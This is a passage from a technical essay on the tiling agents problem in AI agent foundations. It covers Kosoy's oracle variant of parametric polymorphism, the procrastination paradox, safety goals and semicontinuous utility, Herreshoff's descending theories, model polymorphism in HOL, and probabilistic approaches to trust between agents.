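An agent with no cap can license a successor with any finite cap, and the countdown starts there. The theories then descend as in Fallenstein and Soares's chain, where the agent that arrives at the base theory cannot justify another rewrite. Here the ninth agent has lost the extra strength and has only plain T_κ, but it can still license a copy of itself, and the copy can do the same, so the line never has to stop.

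A cap that depends on the successor's age would avoid the decline. Let a successor built at tick t use κ > m only if it acts at tick t+m+2 or later. If κ > m+1, the parent can use (17) as before. If κ is m+1 or less, then t+κ is at most t+m+1, which is before the successor acts, so the default still holds at every tick the parent must account for. The parent needs no largeness axiom for this proof, and the successor can build agents under the same rule. The gain is small, though, because a successor that acts at once still has only plain T_κ, and waiting adds nothing for goals the successor can check by finite calculation. For those goals, plain T_κ already permits whatever the levels T+n can prove safe. The rule also doesn't help with a goal like pressing the button by tick t+κ, because when κ is small, that deadline passes before the successor acts, and the default leaves the button unpressed.

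## An oracle that always answers that κ is larger

The agents could not pass on the largeness axioms because a parent does not know which of them its successor will use. It can infer that the successor relied on "κ > m" for some m, but it cannot prove κ > m without knowing m. In 2014 Vanessa Kosoy, posting on LessWrong as Squark, proposed a variant in which the successor must query a black box (Kosoy calls it an oracle) before relying on such a premise. The agents go back to plain T_κ, and each can ask the box whether κ > n for any number n. If the box answers yes, the agent may use "κ > n" as a premise. The agents assume that κ is some ordinary number and that the box's answers are true, but the box always answers yes.

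Kosoy wanted to extend parametric polymorphism to agents that care about expected utility, but the time limit in rule (10) prevents this. If only the ticks up to t+κ count, anything the agent proves about its total utility must hold even for κ = 0, when hardly any ticks count, so it cannot prove a useful lower bound. In Kosoy's variant, κ is only the number that the box answers questions about and no longer sets a time limit, so the goal can concern the whole future.

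### Asking before acting

The agents are A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. Each performs one action, which covers both what it does in the world and which agent it builds next. An agent that finds no suitable proof performs a default action. The goal G is a sentence about the history, meaning the whole infinite sequence of actions.

The agents' actions depend on the box's answers, so a sentence about the history, even "the water never rises above the top of the dam", is also a sentence about κ. Within the theory, the box's answers are correct by definition, because "A₀ performs b" means that A₀'s program yields b when every question "is κ > n?" is answered correctly.

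The licensing rule is:

(18) A₀ performs b only if, for some number n, T_κ proves "if κ > n and A₀ performs b, then G", and the box has answered yes to "is κ > n?".

Nate Soares at first thought a version of this rule was trivial, because one could choose n so large that κ > n is false, which would make the quoted sentence true for any action. Kosoy replied that "for some n" is outside the proof, so the agent has to name a specific n, and T_κ doesn't prove κ ≤ n for any specific n. Soares would be right if "for some n" were inside the quoted sentence, since n = κ would then always work.

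### The parent's proof

A₁ follows the same rule with one change, which Kosoy calls a twist: it treats the box as answering about κ+1 instead of κ. Let χ be the sentence "if κ > n and A₁ performs c, then G", and let χ⁺, as before, be χ with κ+1 in place of κ. The change affects everything in χ that depends on κ, including the answers that A₁ and its descendants receive. The successor's rule is then:

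(19) A₁ takes a non-default action c only if, for some n, T_κ proves χ⁺ and the box has answered yes to "is κ > n?".

We already met χ⁺ in an attempt to get around Löb's theorem. The schema gives "if κ > 0 and T_κ proves χ⁺, then χ", because the +1 and the −1 cancel. That attempt failed because T_κ may prove χ without proving χ⁺. This problem does not arise here, because A₁ is programmed to search for a proof of χ⁺.

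A₀ can now license the construction of A₁. It needs one assumption about the world, that if it builds A₁ and A₁ performs the default, then G holds. Its proof in T_κ goes as follows:

1. From the code of A₁, if A₁ performs an action c other than the default, then for some n, T_κ proves χ⁺ and the box has confirmed that κ > n.
2. By the schema, if κ > 0, then χ is true. That is, if κ > n and A₁ performs c, then G.
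3. Both conditions in χ hold. A₁ does perform c, and κ > n because the box confirmed it. So G holds.
4. If A₁ performs the default, G holds by assumption.
5. Therefore, if κ > 0 and A₀ builds A₁, then G.

This is the sentence rule (18) requires for n = 0. A₀ asks the box whether κ > 0, gets a yes, and builds A₁.

Step 3 was impossible with the largeness axioms. It works here because A₁ cannot use a premise about κ until the box has confirmed it, and A₀ can see this from A₁'s program without knowing the number. The twist is also needed, because without it the schema would turn A₁'s premise into κ−1 > n, which the answer "κ > n" does not imply, and the conclusion would be about a history in which the box answers about κ−1.

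The proof does not use ticks, delays or the form that G takes. Soares nevertheless suspected at one point that the variant reduced to the original method. He observed that the parent's argument needs only the premise κ > 0, and that the parent still does not trust the last agent in a chain of κ. Kosoy agreed about the chain but said that the variant differs in the goal. In the original method, G has to be about the first κ ticks, whereas here it could be "at step m, the action must equal m²", for every m.

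Soares also questioned how a parent could know that its successor's box is accurate. Kosoy answered that the question does not arise as long as the successor is a new program on the same hardware with the same box, because the theory defines an agent's actions as the output of its program with a truthful box. If the successor were a new machine with its own box, the parent would need to check that box. Kosoy thought this possible up to some finite level of confidence but did not claim to have solved the problem. This restriction is a weakness, because Yudkowsky's complaint that the quining programs treat modifying oneself differently from building another machine applies to some extent here too.

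### Later generations ask about larger numbers

A₁ can license A₂ by the same proof if A₂ treats the box as answering about κ+2. The proof again leaves the condition κ > 0. But A₁ treats the box as answering about κ+1, so it has to rewrite this condition as κ+1 > 1 and ask the box about 1. A₂ asks about 2, and in general Aᵢ asks about i.

If a truthful box reported on some fixed number k, A₀ would take κ to be k, A₁ would take it to be k−1, A₂ k−2, and so on. Each agent needs its own κ to be greater than 0. If k were 3, A₀, A₁ and A₂ would each get a yes, but A₃ would ask whether k is greater than 3 and get a no, so it could not use this argument to license a successor of the same design. Unlike agents under the original rule, these agents learn something about κ, and they expect the line of successors to end this way.

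The real box never answers no, so the line continues. Every agent's theory allows for an end that does not come.

### What the answers are true of

The oracle's answers are the largeness axioms, and only a nonstandard number fits them all. But every finite set of answers fits some ordinary number. If nobody has asked about a number larger than 5,000, a truthful oracle for κ = 5,001 would have given the same answers.

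This is enough for κ-free sentences. If T_κ proves "if κ > n, then φ" and φ is κ-free, we can give κ the value n+1 and conclude that φ is true. By (13), the agents can reach every κ-free theorem of every T+n in this way, so no generation has to use a weaker theory than its parent. Under plain T_κ, an agent could not prove that a visitor's Goodstein sequence would end and that a button would then be pressed, because the proof needs κ > 0. With the oracle, the agent can ask whether κ > 0 and use the answer to complete the proof.

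Sentences about later agents are harder, because those agents will consult the box too. In the reservoir example, suppose one agent acts at each tick, and A₀ acted on a proof that the water never rises above the top of the dam. Suppose also that the water does rise above it at tick 1,000. By then the agents have asked only finitely many questions, and we can say the largest number they have asked about is 5,000. If κ were 5,001, a truthful box would have given the same answers, so the agents would have done the same things and the water would still have risen above the dam at tick 1,000. That contradicts A₀'s theorem, which is true for every ordinary value of κ, including 5,001, so the water cannot rise above the dam at tick 1,000.

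The truthful box would answer no to some later question, and the two histories might then diverge. This does not affect the argument, because the flood would already have happened in both.

### The button that nobody presses

The argument about the dam fails when the goal is the one in the procrastination paradox, that someone presses a certain button at some time. Soares guessed that Kosoy's agents were vulnerable to the paradox, and Kosoy confirmed it ("It surely is").

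Let the default be to press the button. A₀ considers waiting and building A₁, an agent of the same design. If A₁ performs the default, it presses the button and G holds, so the one assumption about the world is satisfied and A₀'s proof goes through. A₀ asks whether κ > 0, gets a yes, and may wait. A₁ asks whether κ > 1, also gets a yes, and may wait too. If each agent prefers waiting whenever it is allowed to, none of them ever presses the button.

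A truthful box would have prevented this. If k = 3, the box answers no to A₃, which then presses the button unless it finds another argument for waiting. If k is a million, a million agents wait first, but the goal doesn't depend on speed. A₀'s theorem is therefore true for every ordinary value of κ, but no agent presses the button when the box always answers that κ is larger.

Compare this with Kosoy's list of outputs, 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, where the first departure must be the default, 0. Each agent can check the earlier outputs by running its predecessors' programs. Suppose that, in both cases, an agent considers only the default and the plan of continuing with a successor of its own design:

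| The box | Outputs for the list | Actions for the button |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, reports on 3 | 1, 2, 5, 0 | wait, wait, wait, press |
| Truthful, reports on 5 | 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, 0 | five waits, then press |
| Always answers yes | 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, ... without end | wait without end |

As the number grows, the entries in each column approach the entry in the last row. That last entry achieves the goal for the list, as the earlier entries do, but not for the button.

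The agents can reason validly and still fail because T_κ with the largeness axioms has models that contain nonstandard numbers. In those models, the box's answers are all correct and the sentence "someone presses the button" is true. But the press takes place at a nonstandard step, later than every step that will ever occur, so every agent with an ordinary number waits.

Fallenstein and Soares give a formal version of the paradox in which pressing has utility 1 and waiting has the utility of whatever the next agent does. An agent may wait only if it proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing. It can see from the next agent's code that its successor will either press or have a proof that waiting is at least as good. To conclude that waiting has utility 1, it has to trust that proof, and Fallenstein and Soares make this possible by giving it a theory that includes a soundness schema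 for itself. That theory is inconsistent, but Kosoy's agents show that the inconsistency is not to blame for the paradox, because T_κ is consistent and its theorems are true for every ordinary κ.

Formal proof is not essential either, since *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* sets up the same situation with probabilities. The agents consult a device, unrelated to Kosoy's box, that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the device. Agent i must press if the probability that some later agent presses is less than 1, and otherwise may choose freely. Suppose the probability that agent i or a later one presses were less than 1. Then the probability for the later agents alone would also be less than 1, so agent i would have to press, making the first probability 1, a contradiction. The device must therefore report, at every step, that someone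 is certain to press. Given this report, every agent is free to wait, and it is consistent that they all do.

A commenter there says the fault is an induction without a base case. Each agent's reason for waiting refers to the next agent's reason, and no agent has a reason of its own. The commenter adds that the button does get pressed if something guarantees that the line ends, such as a finite universe or a countdown that the first agent builds in. In Kosoy's variant, κ is such a countdown. The theory includes it, and the proof that T_κ is true depends on it, but the box keeps it from ever running out in the world.

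### Goals that fail at a definite step

Kosoy gave Soares the condition that every history that fails the goal has a finite initial part that already makes failure certain. The dam example meets this condition, but the button example doesn't, because a press is still possible after any finite number of waits.

To see why the condition is enough, suppose the actual history fails a goal that meets it. Take an initial part that makes failure certain, and let N be the largest number that A₀ or any agent acting in that part has asked about. If κ were N+1 and the box answered truthfully, the history would have the same initial part, so it would fail too. But A₀'s theorem is true when κ is N+1, so that history must also achieve the goal, which is a contradiction.

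Computer scientists call goals of this kind safety properties and contrast them with liveness properties, which no finite initial part of a history can rule out. "Someone presses the button" is a liveness property, and so is "the agents open the gates again and again, without end". Many goals combine the two. The argument shows that, for any goal, no finite part of the actual history makes success impossible. This is all we want for the dam, but it doesn't help with the button, since someone can always still press it.

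A much weaker kind of trust protects nearly the same goals. Suppose a parent knows only that its successor's theory S contains PA and is consistent. Fallenstein shows in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the parent can then trust S's proofs of Π₁ sentences. These have the form "for every t, the condition holds at t", where a finite calculation can check the condition for each t. If such a sentence is false, it fails at some particular t, and the calculation for that t gives a proof of the failure in PA, and therefore in S. S would be inconsistent if it also proved the sentence, so any Π₁ sentence that S proves must be true. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", in a world that a computer could simulate.

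Kosoy's class of goals is a little wider because it includes some whose failure may not show up in any finite calculation. One example is "every number that the agents output is the code of a program that eventually halts", which fails as soon as the agents output the code of a program that runs forever. Fallenstein's argument does not cover this goal, but Kosoy's agents can be trusted with it because T_κ is true, and not only consistent, for every ordinary κ.

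### Semicontinuous utility

Kosoy thought the paradox was not a severe problem and only meant that the utility function has to be semicontinuous. This requirement extends the condition on goals to agents that rank outcomes as better or worse.

Two histories count as close if they agree for a long time. Let U(h) be the utility of a history h. U is upper semicontinuous, which is the kind of semicontinuity that matters here, if the following holds for every history h and every margin ε > 0:

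(20) There is a step m such that every history that agrees with h up to step m has utility less than U(h) + ε.

In other words, if we follow h for long enough, no continuation can be much better than h. The button violates this condition. Let h be the history in which nobody ever presses it, with utility 0. However long we follow h, someone could still press the button at the next step and bring the utility to 1. For a goal that is either achieved (utility 1) or not (utility 0), condition (20) with ε = 1/2 is our earlier condition for goals, that every failing history has an initial part after which all continuations fail.

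Upper semicontinuity guarantees that if A₀ acts on a proof that the utility will be at least r, then it will be. Let h be the actual history. For any ε > 0, let m be the step given by (20). As before, some truthful box would have led to a history that agrees with h up to step m. That history has utility at least r, because A₀'s theorem is true of it, and less than U(h) + ε, by (20). So U(h) > r − ε for every ε > 0, which means U(h) is at least r.

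According to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Fallenstein suggested a stronger requirement for the version with probabilities, that the utility function be continuous, so that sufficiently late actions make only a small difference, for better or worse. Discounting has this effect. The same discussion raises a doubt about whether there is any t for which a wonderful civilization that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Someone who thinks there is no such t has a discontinuous utility function, because the histories with ever later deaths approach the history with no death, but their utilities stay well below that history's utility.

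This objection does not apply to Kosoy's condition. Upper semicontinuity rules out a limit that is much worse than the histories that approach it, as with the button, but it allows a limit that is much better. If the civilization dies at step t and cannot come back, every history that agrees with this one through step t contains the same death. An agent can therefore value indefinite survival far above any finite span and still satisfy (20). But it cannot want something to happen eventually while being indifferent to how long it takes.

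How much of a loss this is depends on whether such goals matter. The same discussion offered one reason to think they do: a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal agent that keeps waiting lacks some piece of human reasoning. A later commenter there still found the paradox hard to take seriously intuitively, because many ways of reasoning go wrong in infinite situations and such situations seem unlikely.

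### The extension to infinite ordinals

Kosoy was more troubled by the agents' expectation that their line would come to an end. In *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* Kosoy tried to remove it by letting κ be an infinite ordinal. Ordinals continue the counting sequence past all the ordinary numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω·2, and the sequence goes on from there. Kosoy fixed some ordinal α, with number codes for all the smaller ones so that a computer could compare them, and let κ stand for an ordinal below α. The box now answers whether κ is larger than a given ordinal. The new schema is:

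(21) For every x and every ordinal i smaller than κ, if the theory proves φ(x̄), then φ(x) holds with i in place of κ.

The agents were supposed to learn about their own line. If A₀ verified κ ≥ ω, it would know that the line is infinite. To know that A₁ will know this too, it would have to verify κ ≥ ω+1. To know that all the agents will know it, A₀ would have to verify κ ≥ ω·2, and to know that they will all know that they all know it, κ ≥ ω·3.

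Soares objected that no line could be infinite in this way, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Kosoy replied that each generation only changes how it reads the box, so the agents do not descend through the ordinals. But the new theory did not support this change of reading, and Kosoy later withdrew the construction.

The parent's proof fails at the step that uses the schema. A₁ has proved a sentence about κ+1. Schema (21) lets the parent replace κ with any smaller ordinal i, which gives a sentence about i+1. The parent needs a sentence about κ, so it needs an i for which i+1 is κ. For κ = 8 it can take i = 7, and for κ = ω+3, i = ω+2. But ω is a limit ordinal, so it has no immediate predecessor. Every ordinal below ω is a natural number, and adding 1 to it gives another natural number. The parent would therefore get sentences about histories in which the box reports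 on 8 or on a million, but none about the history in which it reports on ω.

Restricting κ to ordinals that have a predecessor would not have achieved what Kosoy wanted. A line that starts at ω+3 reaches ω after three generations, and the proof stops there. Every ordinal is either 0, a limit, or a finite number of steps above one of these, so by this argument the agents would still expect their line to end after finitely many generations. Kosoy left the post online for the discussion under it. The error does not affect the version with ordinary numbers, since every one above 0 has a predecessor.

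## What the agent is asked to believe, and how other methods compare

Kosoy tried infinite ordinals because the agents falsely expected their line of successors to end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out a related fault in their own method, plain T_κ. An agent that believes the theorems of T_κ has to believe something about κ, and it is hard to say what.

### A number nobody can find out about

A₁ proves that if it builds A₂ at tick 10, every tick up to 10+κ is acceptable. We can substitute any number for κ, so we conclude that the dam is safe at every tick. The agent cannot do this, because in its theory κ is one definite natural number. T_κ proves that κ is either even or odd, and that it is either below 990 or not, but it never proves which. So the agent must treat κ as a particular finite number about which it knows nothing.

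No observation bears on κ, so the agent can't estimate it the way someone could estimate the number of fish in a reservoir by netting a few. Nothing could ever settle a bet on whether κ is even. An agent that weighs probabilities would want to know how likely κ is to be at least 990 before deciding whether A₂ is worth building, but no answer is better than any other.

The agents' safety depends on their not knowing the value of κ, whereas most reasoners do better when they learn more about a quantity they are unsure of. If an agent came to accept κ = 5, rule (10) would make it look only five ticks ahead, and it could approve a gate movement that bursts the dam on the sixth.

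Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also suggest reading the agent as one that acts only when the action is safe for κ steps in every model of T_κ. By the completeness theorem, this is the same as having a proof, so the agent's behavior does not change. On this reading, κ takes different values in different models instead of being a single hidden fact. The ordinary numbers with κ = 0, κ = 1, κ = 2 and so on are all models of T_κ, so an action that passes the test is safe for any finite number of steps. The bet on whether κ is even is also no longer a puzzle, because the agent declines any bet that it would lose in some of the models.

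"Every model" includes the nonstandard ones, which makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. Let T be PA, and suppose the machine that floods the building searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC instead of PA. If ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the machine is harmless, but the agent still cannot license switching it on. ZFC can carry out the soundness proof for T_κ, so if T_κ proved that the machine does no harm up to tick t+κ, ZFC could conclude that the machine never does any harm. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So in some model of T_κ the machine finds an alleged proof of 0 = 1 by tick t+κ, where both κ and the alleged proof are nonstandard. We can build a machine of this sort for any theory an agent might use, so the excess caution comes from acting on proofs in general, not from κ.

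On Soares's reading, the agent does not care what happens after step κ, which makes its goal odd instead of its beliefs. Nobody would set out to build such an agent, since the people below the dam care about tick 1,000 whatever κ is. The reading in terms of models seems to me a better account of which actions are permitted, because it involves nothing the agent would have to find out. Neither reading helps the agent choose between two permitted actions, which is where Kosoy ran into trouble with expected utility.

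### From each number to all numbers

Someone who is sure that they believe φ(n) for each number n will normally conclude that φ holds for all numbers, but T_κ does not permit this step.

Suppose again that T is PA, and that the visitor chooses the starting number for a Goodstein sequence. For any particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches zero, and PA also proves that it has such a proof for every starting number. So before the visitor arrives, the agent knows that T_κ has a proof for whatever number he picks. But the agent can prove in advance that the sequence will end whatever he picks only by assuming κ > 0.

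I think this is a weaker objection to T_κ than it seems, because no consistent theory of this kind can take the step in every case. Let S be any such theory, and let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof in S of 0 = 1". If n does not code such a proof, S proves φ(n) by calculation. If n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). This argument can be carried out in S, so S proves that for every n, S has a proof of φ(n). If S could then infer "for all n, φ(n)", it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

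So an agent cannot have the general rule that we seem to follow without effort. T_κ at least offers a conditional version of it.

### A theorem on somebody else's screen

The other missing ability is trusting reasoning done outside the agent. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that cannot trust a theorem in its own notebook. In the December 2013 post *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein describes an AI that finds an automated theorem prover. The AI establishes that the prover reasons in PA, as the AI itself does, and sees a useful lemma on its display. The AI can prove in PA that a proof of the lemma exists, but by Löb's theorem this does not in general let it use the lemma. Yudkowsky objects that such an agent treats a proof checked inside its own head differently from the same proof checked elsewhere.

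T_κ does not remove the difference. Suppose the prover uses T_κ and displays this theorem at tick 10:

If the agent opens the gate at tick 10, every tick up to 10+κ is acceptable.

If the agent had found the proof itself, rule (10) would let it open the gate. From the display it learns only that if κ > 0, every tick up to 10+κ−1 is acceptable. That is one tick short, as it was for a parent whose successor could act within the same tick. (If the display also showed the proof, the agent could check it line by line and make it its own.)

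A lemma without κ, such as "the dam wall never cracks", causes less trouble. The agent learns that if κ > 0, the wall never cracks. If κ = 0, the agent only has to check tick 10, so it can often act anyway.

Fallenstein tells a story to explain why some loss of this kind may be right. A young mathematician relies on a surprising theorem that she heard from her thesis advisor. She has established that her advisor reasons as she does and never states a theorem without a proof. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone's "proof" is that the previous person had one, but nobody has ever proved the theorem.

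Fallenstein concludes that something must decrease along the chain, so that after finitely many links we reach a person who did the work. With T+3, T+2 and T+1, the strength of the theory decreases. Weaver suggested keeping the theory fixed and counting the links instead. The AI may act if PA proves that the action is safe, if PA proves that PA proves it, or so on for any finite number of repetitions of "PA proves". When the prover displays a lemma A, and the AI can prove that A makes the action safe, the AI can prove that PA proves the action safe, which is now enough for it to act.

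The count has to be visible, though. If the prover displays every lemma it trusts in this extended sense without the number, the AI learns only that A is provable at some level, not which one. Showing the number too solves this problem. A prover that has read "A, 1584" on another display must show at least 1585.

With T_κ the count turns up in the theorem itself. Suppose one person proves a κ-free theorem A and the others pass it on:

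| Links from the person who proved A | What a reasoner with T_κ can assert | Weaver's number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 |
| 1 | If κ > 0, then A | 1 |
| 2 | If κ > 1, then A | 2 |
| 6 | If κ > 5, then A | 6 |

The assertion gets weaker with every link, so a chain without a beginning never supports it. A listener who knows only that somebody has proved "if κ > m, then A" for some m cannot conclude A, for the same reason that a parent cannot when it does not know which largeness axioms its successor will use.

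Unsafe actions can qualify as trustworthy if the formula for trust does not state the count. The diagonal lemma provides a formula under which an action is "trustworthy" if it is safe or if PA proves that it is trustworthy. PA can then prove that if it proves an action trustworthy, the action is trustworthy. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that every action is trustworthy, including bursting the dam. This argument formalizes the endless chain of advisors.

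Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that an endless chain needs an infinitely large world, and answered in the post that standard mathematics can describe such worlds rigorously. If a theory allowed the advisors' reasoning, we could take 0 = 1 as their theorem and translate the story into an actual proof of 0 = 1 in that theory.

### Descending theories that prove a falsehood

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a method Herreshoff devised that works without κ. It uses an infinite sequence of theories, T−0, T−1, T−2 and so on, each of which extends T and trusts the next. The first agent reasons in T−0, its successor in T−1, and so on. No agent trusts the theory it reasons in, and there is always another theory for the next successor because the sequence is infinite.

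The simple version, where T−n has the soundness schema for T−(n+1), fails. If we raise every index in a proof by one, a proof in T−0 becomes a proof in T−1. T−0 can prove this general fact, so trusting T−1 comes to the same thing as trusting itself, and Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. Herreshoff therefore puts a condition in front of the schema. T−n has this axiom for every formula φ:

(22) If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, and T−(n+1) proves φ, then φ.

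Let T be PA, and assume that ZFC is consistent. The condition is then true for every ordinary n, and PA can prove it for any particular n by direct calculation, so each agent can use the schema for its successor's theory. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, since that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. T−0 can therefore no longer justify raising all the indices at once, and the contradiction does not arise.

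This means the agents need neither a time limit nor an unknown number, and they can use the original licensing rule, "b leads to G or ∅", for any goal.

An agent that uses T−0 has to believe that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is in fact consistent, this is a false belief about ordinary numbers. T−0 can prove that it would itself be inconsistent if the condition held for all n. It therefore also proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. Such an agent could wait forever for a search to succeed, as could one that reasons in PA plus the negation of Con(PA).

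The procrastination paradox also comes back. The agent with T−n can rely on its successor's proof in T−(n+1) that someone will press the button later, so every agent may wait.

T_κ lacks the unrestricted licensing rule, but its theorems are true whatever ordinary number κ stands for. I would accept that tradeoff, because it is easier to work around having to divide a goal into ticks than to work with an agent that is wrong about what a computer search will find.

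### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, carry the idea over to HOL4, working software for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), which is much stronger than PA. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. They want to let an update change the replacement mechanism too, as long as it comes with a proof that the new version is safe. This is more liberal than requiring every update to keep the mechanism exactly as it was.

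The system then needs to get from "HOL proves that this update is safe" to "this update is safe". Fallenstein and Kumar formalize HOL inside HOL and call the two copies "inner" and "outer". Whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms. So if outer HOL can construct a model in which each inner sentence means the same as its outer counterpart, it can prove that the sentence is true. By Gödel's theorem, outer HOL cannot construct such a model from its own axioms. It also needs the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by taking power sets or by uniting fewer than that many of them.

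One such cardinal pays for one inference. The inner proof cannot use the same assumption, so an outer proof that assumes two nested inaccessible cardinals can trust inner proofs that assume one, and so on up. So far this is the old hierarchy, with cardinals for levels. The step that corresponds to κ is to let the number of cardinals be a variable, t. Say that a version v is safe for t updates if v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Fallenstein and Kumar's automation proves, for every v:

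(23) If HOL proves "for all t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then v is safe for t updates", then for all t, if there are t+1 nested inaccessible cardinals, v is safe for t updates.

Suppose the initial system accepts an update only with a proof of the quoted sentence, and we have checked everything about the system apart from its updates. If there are t+1 cardinals, (23) shows that every update it accepts is safe for t updates. The initial system is therefore safe for t+1 updates, because the replacement itself counts as one. So HOL proves the quoted sentence about the initial system too, and the system would accept a copy of itself. The principle uses up one cardinal, but the replacement makes up for this by adding one update, much as a tick of delay makes up for the step lost by T_κ. The proof may build a different model for each t, hence the name "model polymorphism".

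The worry about κ as a belief does not arise here, because t in (23) is an ordinary variable bound by "for all t", and the quoted sentence has a plain meaning that a skeptic can dispute. If there were only five nested inaccessible cardinals, the guarantee would end after five updates.

But to conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, its designers must accept that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a model of HOL where this holds exists if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger infinity whose size equals the number of inaccessible cardinals below it. Set theorists study such cardinals. For T_κ, the designers only have to accept that T is sound and carry out the induction on κ.

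The software proves principles like (23) automatically for a given safety property. Fallenstein and Kumar left the self-replacing system for later work. They also had in mind a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. An existing prover, Milawa, allows this if the user proves that the old checker could have proved everything the new one accepts. Their approach would require only that whatever the new checker proves is true, so the new checker could be stronger than the old one.

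### No closer to losing than the parent

One can also count steps in plain PA. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a short 2017 post by the LessWrong writer cousin_it, introduced the chocolate game that Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* later adapted. A program X wins if it accepts chocolate, every successor it accepts also accepts chocolate, and so on down the line. The programs can query an oracle that determines whether PA proves a given sentence.

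The post first tries a plausible rule that turns out to accept too much, under which X accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, so is Y." X accepts itself under this rule, but it also accepts programs that refuse chocolate. Let Y be such a program, and suppose PA proves that X accepts Y. Then PA also proves that X is not a winner, so "if X is a winner, so is Y" is trivially provable, and X does accept Y. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that X accepts Y.

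The rule that works compares the two programs step by step:

(24) The agent accepts Y only if PA proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then Y cannot lose within n steps.

Losing in one step means refusing chocolate, and losing in two means accepting a program that refuses it. Steps count generations rather than computing time, because otherwise a bad program could pass the test by running slowly. X accepts itself, since the condition is then trivial, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

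The proof that X wins is an induction from outside PA. X always accepts chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. PA is sound, so no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either. Therefore neither X nor its successors can lose in two steps, and so on. The post leaves open whether this is related to parametric polymorphism, but the induction is very similar to the one for T_κ, with n in place of κ. But n is a variable inside an ordinary sentence of PA, so there is no need to ask which number it is. X believes that Y is no closer to losing than X is.

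This makes the rule the least demanding of the methods, and for the chocolate game I see no reason to prefer κ. It is less clear how far the rule extends. The game has one worldly decision, and the programmer gets it right in advance, which provides the first step of the induction, but an agent at a reservoir has to find out which of its own actions are safe. Rule (24) is also one sentence about one kind of failure, whereas the schema of T_κ applies to every formula, including sentences that mention proofs.

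Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* uses provably good successors rather than rule (24). Payor calls this solution brittle because it had to be designed by hand for the problem. He would like it to follow from a theory that keeps better track of proof lengths or self-trust and takes "some lesson" from parametric polymorphism.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Some researchers have given up on proofs of safety. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with theorems about agents that maximize expected utility. In that paper, one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second.

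Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation one is in. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. The theorem for this version assumes that only outward behavior matters to the agent's success. A robot could use a soldering iron to rewire itself so that it will later turn left, or it could pretend to use the soldering iron and later decide to turn left. The results are the same, so the robot never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

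But this agent has already made all its later decisions, so it is not trusting anyone. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to a version that chooses each response separately and knows only that its other choices will follow the same rule. They prove that, under several assumptions, this agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either. One assumption is that a modification can change only a single response and cannot set off further modifications. Another rules out cases where two decisions need to be coordinated. The proof relies most on an assumption they call "Faith in Joint Argmax", which requires the agent to expect that its later choice will be at least as good as the best available option, although it does not know which option that is.

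Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing exactly how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they say it almost violates the principle that a parent need not predict its successor. They present the theorems as sketches and say that such results are still far from yielding practical advice.

The κ method and this one are hard to compare directly because they establish different things. In the κ method, A₁ derives its trust in A₂ from A₂'s source code, and because T_κ is sound, we can conclude that the dam is safe. An agent that has no wish to modify itself may still be badly wrong. If it greatly underestimates the risk of a flood, it will trust a successor that makes the same mistake. But it can weigh a small risk against a large benefit, which rule (10) does not allow.

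Demski had explained the change of direction in the discussion of a November 2024 call for collaborators. The commenter Towards_Keeperhood asked how important the Löbian obstacle still was. In a reply listed under Demski's name in *All of Towards_Keeperhood's Comments + Replies*, Demski had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". Probabilistic results seemed strong enough to Demski, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and expected value seemed a better way to understand what agents do. Demski also thought it was a mistake to try to prove a safety condition for every action, and better to prove properties of the whole system, show that they persist under assumptions as reasonable as possible, and check what happens when the assumptions are slightly false. Demski still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

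The last of these reasons seems to me the strongest, because real machines make errors and T_κ provides no way to say that a successor is probably safe. The objection that T_κ looks suspicious is harder to sustain after *Understanding Trust*. T_κ is provably sound, even though an unspecified number is a strange thing to put in an agent's theory. Faith in Joint Argmax, by contrast, is an assumption that the agent judges its own future choices well, which is close to what a theory of self-trust was supposed to explain. Working with proofs also doesn't require judging actions one by one, since Fallenstein and Kumar's condition applies to a whole system and the updates it permits.

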